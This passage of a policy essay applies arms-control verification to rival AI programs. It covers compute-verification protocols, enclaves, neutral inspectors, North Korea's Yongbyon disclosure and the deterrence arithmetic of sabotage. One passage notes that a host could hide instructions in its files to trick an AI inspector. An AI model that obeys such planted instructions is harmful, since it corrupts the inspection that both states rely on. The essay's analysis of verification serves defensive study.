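Shrouds don't help when inspectors need to check an object that is itself secret. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to verify plutonium from dismantled warheads without learning its shape or exact composition, which could reveal how the weapons worked.

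Information barriers combine equipment and procedures to take a detailed measurement but release only a simple answer. In a plutonium inspection, the material stays in a closed container while detectors measure its radiation. A computer then determines whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons-grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each property. If the agreed amount is 2 kilograms and the container holds 4, the inspector learns only that it holds more than 2.

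Each side has reason to distrust the device. Inspectors may suspect that a device built by the host shows green whatever is in the container. The host may suspect that a device built by the inspectors has a hidden memory or transmitter. The host also won't want the inspectors to take the device apart after it has measured a real weapon.

The host and the inspectors can reduce this double trust problem by designing the device together and choosing copies at random. Suppose the host supplies ten machines, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one machine, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspectors use it and a 90 percent chance that they take it apart. But this works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged machine. Researchers have hidden changes in computer chips by altering the materials' electrical properties, without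 adding any parts.

Inspectors could instead compare each warhead with a template, a warhead they know is genuine because they took it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that such a test has to catch fakes, confirm genuine warheads and protect their secrets. It is hard to prove that radiation measurements reveal nothing sensitive, because they contain so much information.

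The Trilateral Initiative produced prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but the IAEA never used them to monitor warhead material. They show that the approach was technically promising, but they don't show that rivals would rely on it in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also points out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, whereas no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous. A neutral body could more easily check how much computation went into the system.

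### Checking the size of a training run

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a way for rival states to check a data center without relying on a chip that both trust. He presents the system as a working draft. His example follows a single request to an AI model, but a neutral body could adapt the method to check a training run.

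Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A host declares a run that uses 10,000 chips for 25 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations and is within the limit. But the building has 100,000 chips, and the host could secretly use some of the others to enlarge the run. The check would work as follows:

1. Before the run, the neutral body counts the chips and inspects the cables, so that data can enter or leave each group of chips only through a monitored connection.
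2. During the run, the monitors turn the data into hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if the data changes but don't reveal it. The neutral body receives the hashes, and the host keeps the data.
3. The host records what the chips did in each stretch of work. For training, it also saves copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals.
4. The neutral body picks some stretches at random, and the host loads the data for them into a sealed computing room inside the data center.
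5. Two sets of computers, one trusted by each side, compare the data with the hashes and repeat the computations. They also add up all the work recorded as training.
6. If both sets agree, they release a result through a link that both sides can watch.

The neutral body sees the building, the number of chips and the hashes, but not the training data, methods or model weights. It tells the rival only whether it confirmed that the run stayed within the limit.

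Random checks are good at catching large violations. Suppose the host divides the building's work into 10,000 equal stretches, of which the declared run accounts for 1,000. To double the run secretly, the host has to falsify the records of another 1,000 stretches. Checking 50 of the 10,000 at random has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one false record, and rerunning the 50 checked stretches adds 0.5 percent to the building's computation. If the host falsifies ten stretches, the chance falls to 5 percent, but the run grows by only 1 percent.

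The repeated computation also has to give the same result. AI systems often produce slightly different results when rerun, which would give a cheater an excuse for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that finished models could reproduce their outputs exactly if the checker knew the relevant settings. This doesn't establish that a training run spread over thousands of chips could be reproduced exactly.

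A fault could also cause a mismatch, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches. Such a system might check millions of pieces of work a day. If it made one false accusation per 100,000 checks, a million checks a day would produce ten false accusations.

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal too much if the rival chooses the question. The rival could narrow the size of a training run to about one part in a thousand with ten answers, by asking each time whether the run was above or below a chosen size. An answer issued as soon as a run ended would also reveal the date. The neutral body could reduce these leaks by asking fixed questions and reporting every three months, but a developer could then finish and copy a forbidden model before the next report.

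Cankaya thinks a check on total training compute is too coarse to catch secret development or misuse. He wants evidence of every piece of work, which would also let inspectors check how the host uses its models. That would tell the rival more about a program's purpose, but the host would have to keep a vast archive of its most sensitive data. Daley fears that a rival could search such records later with better software, but this rival would hold only hashes, so it would have to steal the archive first.

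### What the tools can do now

Tamper-evident logs are the most mature of these tools. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the ones after it. If an outside body regularly receives the latest hash, the host can't rewrite the record without detection. The log doesn't prove that an entry was true when the host wrote it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host prove a mathematical statement without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of training and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. But the certificate covers only the run the host submitted, so it can't show that nobody used other chips for a second run.

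These proofs also require a great deal of computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing methods can take hundreds of seconds to prove one answer from a model with billions of weights. They propose a less demanding method that checks randomly chosen parts of the computation. IFP, an American policy research organisation, says a prize competition made zero-knowledge methods 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, depending on the category. If a proof takes 300 seconds, one made ten times faster would still take 30 seconds per answer.

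A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a chip that hides data even from the machine's owner and can certify which program ran. Two states could approve a testing program together and run it on a secret model inside the enclave. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests checking that the model tested there is the same one the developer trained or uses, so that the host can't substitute a weaker one. It also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that even a secure certificate doesn't prove the program disclosed only what it should. Power use and the timing of jobs can also reveal a research strategy, even when all the data stays hidden.

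These methods can verify arithmetic, but a rival may want to know whether a project's files show military research. An AI inspector could read the files, answer only yes or no, and then have its memory erased. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examines private data inside an enclave and issues a signed result without revealing the data. The host could hide instructions in its files to trick the inspector, and IFP expects this to become a constant contest between attack and defence.

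The double trust problem arises again here, because either side might have trained the inspector to favour that side. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes using an open-source model and having both parties sign a plan of what it may look for, so that neither can widen the search alone. Outsiders can examine an open-source model, but nobody can yet guarantee that it has no hidden behaviour.

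Daley mentions work that measured and reduced the disclosure of unnecessary information, but only in six limited verification tasks. IFP says that none of the main AI verification technologies is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on them worldwide. It proposes giving teams small data centers and paying prizes to those that break a mock agreement undetected. That would be a much better test than a demonstration by the inventors, although the teams couldn't match the resources of a major intelligence agency.

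### Who could stand between the rivals

A neutral body is useful even if it sometimes leaks. In the earlier example, showing a rival everything lowered q to 0.2 but raised s to 0.8, and the rival attacked. If a neutral body passes on only the reassuring conclusion, s stays at 0.5 and the rival holds back. If the body has a 10 percent chance of also leaking the information that would help an attacker, the host faces a 10 percent risk of attack instead of a certain attack. This assumes that the rival believes the conclusion, which depends partly on who delivers it.

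| Intermediary | Precedent | Why a rival might believe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | The IAEA | Its staff come from many countries | Staff may pass secrets to their governments |
| Third states | Sweden and Switzerland in Korea | They aren't parties to the dispute | They may depend on one side for trade or defence |
| Joint secretariat | The Argentine-Brazilian nuclear agency | The rival's own experts take part | Those experts may be spies, and the two sides may deadlock |
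| Private evaluators | Outside testing of AI companies | They have technical skill | Companies control their access, and governments can silence them |

Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The IAEA also carries out its own checks. The two countries were already improving their relations when they created the agency, so it may be a poor guide to what the United States and China would accept. The joint technical body that Daley proposes could request managed access when the records it received suggested a violation.

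In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues compare past arms control agreements and find that international institutions play an especially large role in inspections between adversaries. They recommend starting with government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international system. Domestic oversight could produce useful records, but by itself it would do little to reassure a foreign rival that distrusted the government as much as the companies.

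The choice also affects who should build the technology. IFP wants an American government body to help lead development because it could secure cooperation from the companies. IFP concedes this may make other governments trust the tools less, but thinks speed probably matters more than international support. That may be sensible for a domestic system. But if the aim is to reassure China, Chinese engineers will need to test the equipment before their government relies on it, and American engineers would want to test Chinese equipment too.

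Cankaya's design reduces the need for an intermediary that everyone trusts, because the rival relies on its own computers in the sealed room. The neutral body would then mainly guard the building and make sure nobody bypasses the monitors. The host still takes a risk by letting a rival's machines process its secrets, even though it can watch everything they send out.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

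In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could learn far more than visitors who come for a few days. They might notice an unreported training run or a gap between what a company says and what its staff do. But Chinese officials would have reason to doubt a reassuring report from American evaluators at an American company, because the US government could classify the most important work, keep it at another site or order the evaluators not to discuss it.

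Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a program is a bid for dominance. The rival expects evaluators to give a clean report on 95 percent of harmless programs but also on 70 percent of dangerous ones, because the sensitive work would happen where the evaluators can't see it. A clean report then lowers the rival's estimate only to 33 percent, and the rival still attacks if its threshold for attacking is 30 percent. If the evaluators could see all the large computing sites, including military ones, and would give a clean report on only 20 percent of dangerous programs, a clean report would lower the estimate to 12 percent.

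The companies' promises would be more useful to a rival if evaluators could publish findings without a company's approval and foreign experts could check the evaluators' methods. A favourable report would also be more believable if the evaluators had already published embarrassing ones. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes recurring, verifiable checks of a laboratory's internal practices. It notes that auditors of a friendly company and inspectors from a hostile state face some of the same problems, such as agreeing on what to check and what to do when a check goes wrong. Embedded evaluators could help solve those problems before two governments try the same methods.

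### Leaks and pressure

A neutral body that never receives the model weights can't leak them. But its staff may learn the layout of a data center, the names of people with access and the dates of important work, all of which could help an attacker. The body can limit the damage by dividing this knowledge among employees and keeping plans on site. However, people break such rules, as inspectors did in the Fordow incident when they took design pages to Vienna, though no intention to spy was proven.

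Outsiders may steal information that an inspection body's staff keep secret. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the computer network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The officers were working from a car parked near its headquarters in The Hague. Russia denied the accusation.

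Governments can also put pressure on inspectors openly. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the same organisation, and its members voted him out. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the Americans wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the convention, which could have complicated the case for war. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. An inspection body that depends on one rival for money, visas or chips could face similar pressure without anyone dismissing its leader.

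A host can even expel the neutral observers. After the Korean War, four countries monitored the armistice. The United Nations side had chosen Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side had chosen Poland and Czechoslovakia. After communist rule ended in Eastern Europe, North Korea no longer regarded the observers its side had chosen as friendly. It forced out the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995. An AI agreement can't prevent an expulsion, but it can specify how quickly the host must accept replacements and what the rival may do if the host refuses.

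## Revealing that an attack would fail

A government that can't convince a rival that its AI program is harmless may still convince it that an attack would fail. This kind of disclosure lowers the rival's estimate of s, the chance that an attack stops the program, but doesn't change q, the rival's belief that the program is a bid for dominance. In the base case, with q at 0.4, s at 0.5, L at 100 and C at 15, the rival expects to gain 20 by attacking, which is more than C. If the government shows that s is really 0.3, the expected gain falls to 12, which is less than C, and the rival holds back.

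Revealing that an attack would fail can protect a dominance-seeking government as well as a peaceful one, because if s is below 0.15, even a rival that is certain of the danger has too little to gain from attacking. But the rival is still afraid and may look for a less costly method. Proof that a program would survive bombing does not protect it from hackers, since a cyberattack that costs the rival only 3 is still worthwhile when s is 0.3.

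### The plant at Yongbyon

North Korea may have made a disclosure of this kind in November 2010. Its officials had always denied that the country was enriching uranium. But when Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, made his seventh visit, they took him and two colleagues from Stanford University to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes looking down from an observation deck at two long halls full of centrifuges.

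Hecker had expected a couple of dozen centrifuges, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. The chief engineer claimed there were 2,000, with a total capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment. Iran then had about 4,000 centrifuges running, with half the total capacity. Hecker calculated that the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, if the centrifuges were rearranged, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least one bomb.

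Hecker could not confirm most of what he heard. His hosts hurried him through the building, refused to give the size of the centrifuges, and didn't show that North Korea had made the parts itself. He thought the plant might be running but could not check. When he said that foreigners would worry about bomb fuel, an official replied that the control room screens showed the plant was set up for reactor fuel, but the guides had walked Hecker past the screens too quickly for him to read them.

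The plant was also a sign that North Korea had other sites. The hosts said they had started building it in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit. *What I Found in North Korea* (Hecker, 2010) calls this "not credible", because centrifuges need special materials and take a long time to get running smoothly together. Hecker thought North Korea had most likely built and operated the equipment somewhere else for years before moving it. He also considered it "highly likely" that the country had a second, secret plant that could make bomb fuel.

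Nobody abroad had noticed the Yongbyon plant, even though it was in the middle of a well-known nuclear site. Hecker had been inside the same building in 2008, when it was a disabled fuel factory. If North Korea could hide a plant there, it could hide one anywhere, and an attacker that bombed Yongbyon would probably leave part of the program intact. By showing Hecker one plant, North Korea led him to infer that there were others, without revealing their locations.

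The visit was also more convincing than a statement. North Korea had announced in 2009 that it would make its own reactor fuel, but an official reminded Hecker that "no one believed us, including you". In 1992 the country had declared less than inspectors could detect, but this time it showed Hecker, who was sceptical, more than he expected.

### What North Korea wanted

It is uncertain whether North Korea meant to deter an attack. Officials told Hecker that the country would keep its nuclear weapons as a deterrent as long as the United States was hostile, but he doesn't report anyone presenting the centrifuges as proof that bombing would fail. North Korea also put the plant at a site the United States had considered bombing in 1994, where it was easier to hit than it would have been at a secret one.

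There is better evidence that North Korea wanted other countries to accept its enrichment program. The hosts also showed Hecker a small power reactor under construction, which would need four tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. The enrichment plant could produce that in about two years. Because the reactor would need fuel, North Korea could describe enrichment as part of a civilian program, and Hecker expected China and Russia to say North Korea was within its rights.

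North Korea also seems to have wanted a stronger bargaining position. Klingner (2010), in *North Korea Pressures U.S. Through Provocations*, thought the country was trying to weaken support for international sanctions. Hecker saw a calculated plan to turn diplomacy in its favour, and his hosts suggested an American-North Korean statement from 2000 as a starting point for talks. Although North Korea may have planned the plant carefully, it may have improvised the visit. Arms Control Today reports that the country apparently decided to show Hecker the plant after Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, urged it to. Pritchard had learned about the plant at Yongbyon earlier that month, and Foreign Ministry officials were surprised that anyone had told him.

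Domestic politics explains why North Korea built the plant better than why it showed the plant to visitors. A 2010 symposium paper from NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, argues that the nuclear programs helped Kim Jong-il keep his regime in place. The new reactor was due in 2012, the centenary of the birth of Kim Il-sung, the country's founder. But a visit by three Americans, who couldn't take photographs inside the plant, was an unlikely way to send a message to North Koreans.

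Even if North Korea wanted to deter an attack, it had other ways to do so. Hecker estimated that it had enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs, and its artillery could hit Seoul. Later that month, North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. South Korea and the United States responded with a naval exercise (Han, 2010). Hecker wrote at the time that a military attack on North Korea was out of the question.

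Suppose North Korea's rival would have suffered harm of 60 from attacking it. With q at 1, s at 0.5 and L at 100, the rival would expect to gain only 50, so it would hold back whether or not it knew about the plant. The absence of an attack after 2010 is therefore weak evidence that the disclosure worked. The visit also caused alarm. In *Remarks Following Meeting with Foreign Minister Kim Sung-hwan*, delivered in Seoul, the American envoy Bosworth (2010) called the news disappointing and one of a series of provocative moves.

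### When it helps to show a secret capability

Some military capabilities stop working once an opponent knows about them. If a state reveals a flaw in an enemy's software to prove that it could attack, the enemy can fix the flaw. But a capability that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) argues that whether a state reveals such a capability in peacetime should depend on how easily the opponent could counter it and whether the state has anything else that serves the same purpose.

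Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States a warning of war that it couldn't easily get any other way. The Soviets could defeat tracking by making their submarines quieter, so the Americans kept it secret until a spy ring led by John Walker, who worked for the US Navy, told the Soviets. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) says the United States took years to recover some of its ability to track the submarines. By the 1980s, American officials thought the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew about the tracking. Admirals then discussed it openly in Congress, hoping to persuade the Soviets that they couldn't keep up.

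The same two questions apply to the defences of an AI program:

| | Rival can counter it quickly | Rival would need years to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| **The program's only protection** | Hide it: the address of a single backup data center | Unclear: one deeply buried data center |
| **One of several protections** | Unclear: one of several software defences | Show it: many spare sites that can take over the work |

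In a 2021 podcast by the journal International Security, Long says that revealing a capability during a crisis may protect a state for only a couple of years, because the opponent can back down, fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute. A government that reveals its backup data center to prevent an attack this week should expect its rival to also target that center next time.

A government can sometimes show what a capability does without showing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while reportedly feeding them false technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this kind of partial disclosure. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users can't practise with it under realistic conditions. A data center's recovery plan may also perform badly if secrecy keeps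 staff from practising it.

### What survives an attack on an AI program

Model weights are the easiest part of a program to protect from an attack because they can be copied. If an attack has an 80 percent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 67 percent with five copies and 99 percent with twenty. But extra copies also make theft more likely. If each copy has an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent with five copies and 33 percent with twenty. The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the copies and storing the keys elsewhere.

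A government can safely announce that a training run is finished and that copies of the model exist in several places. A rival then knows that bombing the data center won't destroy the model. But the developer still needs chips to run the model and to train its successor.

Chips are much harder to protect, because they fill large buildings and may take years to replace. A government can partly make up for losses by moving the surviving chips to its most important project. Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips and its leading project uses 1 million. If an attack destroyed 80 percent of all the chips, the government could give the project half of the remaining 2 million, as many as it had before, and leave the rest for businesses and public services. An emergency law that allowed this would make the plan more believable, but it might also convince the rival that the commercial data centers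 were part of a national bid for dominance.

Skilled staff can't be copied, and if an attacker kills them or frightens them into leaving, their successors may need months to learn the work. The government can spread teams over several cities, keep good records and train deputies. It can then tell the rival that every important job has a trained deputy, without naming the deputies.

A recovery drill could show how these parts work together. Outside observers would choose a large data center and a date, and the developer would have to switch the site off with no advance notice. The developer would then use hashes, the digital fingerprints described earlier, to prove that the same training run had resumed elsewhere. The observers would learn how long recovery took but not where the new site was. The drill wouldn't prove that the program could survive an attack on many sites at once.

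A fast recovery can deter sabotage as well as bombing. In the earlier example, a year's delay saves the rival 40. With q at 0.4 and s at 0.5, the rival expects to gain 8 from an attack, so a cyberattack that costs 3 is worthwhile. If the drill convinces the rival that an attack would cause only three months' delay and save it 10, the expected gain falls to 2, and even the cyberattack is no longer worthwhile.

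### Mazarr's case for resilience

Mazarr's alternative to threats of sabotage, Resilient Equilibrium, centres on resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's program and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also prepare their societies for AI-related attacks and accidents. To protect its AI industry, the United States could hide and disperse parts of it, strengthen likely targets, defend them actively and build spare capacity.

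Mazarr takes the nuclear peace of the Cold War as his model. He argues that it held because neither side could expect to strike first without suffering retaliation, and that constant threats to strike first would have undermined it. He wants the United States to keep many ways to retaliate, which would raise C, while dispersal and spare capacity would lower s.

His advice to hide parts of the AI industry conflicts with his advice to be open. If both governments hide their data centers, neither can learn much about the other's program. Inspectors also can't distinguish a hidden reserve from a secret program. If a government keeps 150,000 chips at undisclosed sites so they survive an attack, inspectors will find those chips missing from the national total.

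A partial solution is to hide where the most important work is being done, as the superpowers hid their missile submarines during the Cold War. Each knew roughly how many submarines the other had, but not where they were at sea. A government can sometimes move work between data centers, so it could declare 60 large data centers and the number of chips in each, but not which one was running its most important project. If the rival could destroy only ten sites and had to guess, s would be about 0.17, and with q at 0.4 the expected gain from an attack would be about 7. However, inspectors who checked what the chips were doing would find out which site mattered. They would have to keep that secret or report only after the work had moved.

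### Vulnerability as a restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja do not want AI programs to be able to survive an attack, because they think states will hesitate to seek dominance if their projects stay "visible and vulnerable" to sabotage by rivals. They argue that a state that rejects demands for transparency and fortifies its program will give its rivals ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. Suppose that, in the base case, fortification lowers s from 0.5 to 0.3 but raises q from 0.4 to 0.6. The rival then expects to gain 18 and still attacks.

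Barnett and Scher point out that mutual vulnerability would require security strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. This balance is hard to maintain because many measures that stop criminals also hinder foreign spies.

Both sides of this argument appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues liken their scheme to nuclear mutual assured destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union reinforced that balance in 1972 by signing a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. The treaty left their cities exposed, but their submarines remained hard to find, so each could still retaliate. The disagreement is partly about whether an AI program is more like a submarine or a missile shield. Protecting a program makes an attack less likely if the program is needed for retaliation, but removes a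 restraint on its owner if the program could defeat the other side's deterrent.

For the United States and China, the second comparison seems closer for now, because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons without advanced AI. If AI develops as gradually as Mazarr expects, a protected program gives the other side little reason to panic. If a sudden lead is possible, protection may leave a frightened rival with worse options. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' programs or stealing their models.

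### Announcing protection before it is ready

A government that announces future protection gives its rival a reason to attack before the work is finished. Suppose the rival puts q at 0.4 but expects to learn within a year whether the program really is a bid for dominance, and is sure that the program won't succeed before then. If it attacks now, with s at 0.5, its expected net gain is 5. If it waits, there is a 40 percent chance that it learns the program is dangerous and can attack for an expected net gain of 35. Otherwise, it avoids a needless war. Waiting therefore has an expected net gain of 14, so the rival waits.

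If the government then announces that it will disperse the program and that s will be only 0.2 in a year, attacking a dangerous program at that point would bring a net gain of just 5. Waiting is now worth 2 to the rival, less than the 5 it expects from attacking immediately. The announcement therefore causes the rival to attack a government that would otherwise have had a year to reassure it.

Disclosure would be safer once the protection is in place. A developer can copy model weights, train deputies and rehearse recovery without attracting much attention, but it can't bury a large data center unnoticed, and a rival may see the construction years before the building offers any protection. North Korea showed Hecker its enrichment plant only after finishing it, so the visit gave nobody a chance to strike before the centrifuges were in place.

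But revealing protection late also shows that the government has been hiding something. Hecker wrote that North Korea had to prove its enrichment program was peaceful, especially because it had denied having one for years. A government can partly avoid this by saying early that it keeps backups and recovery plans, as any large company would, and giving the details only once the backups and plans work. That would not help with a large secret data center, because revealing it would make the rival wonder what else the government had hidden.
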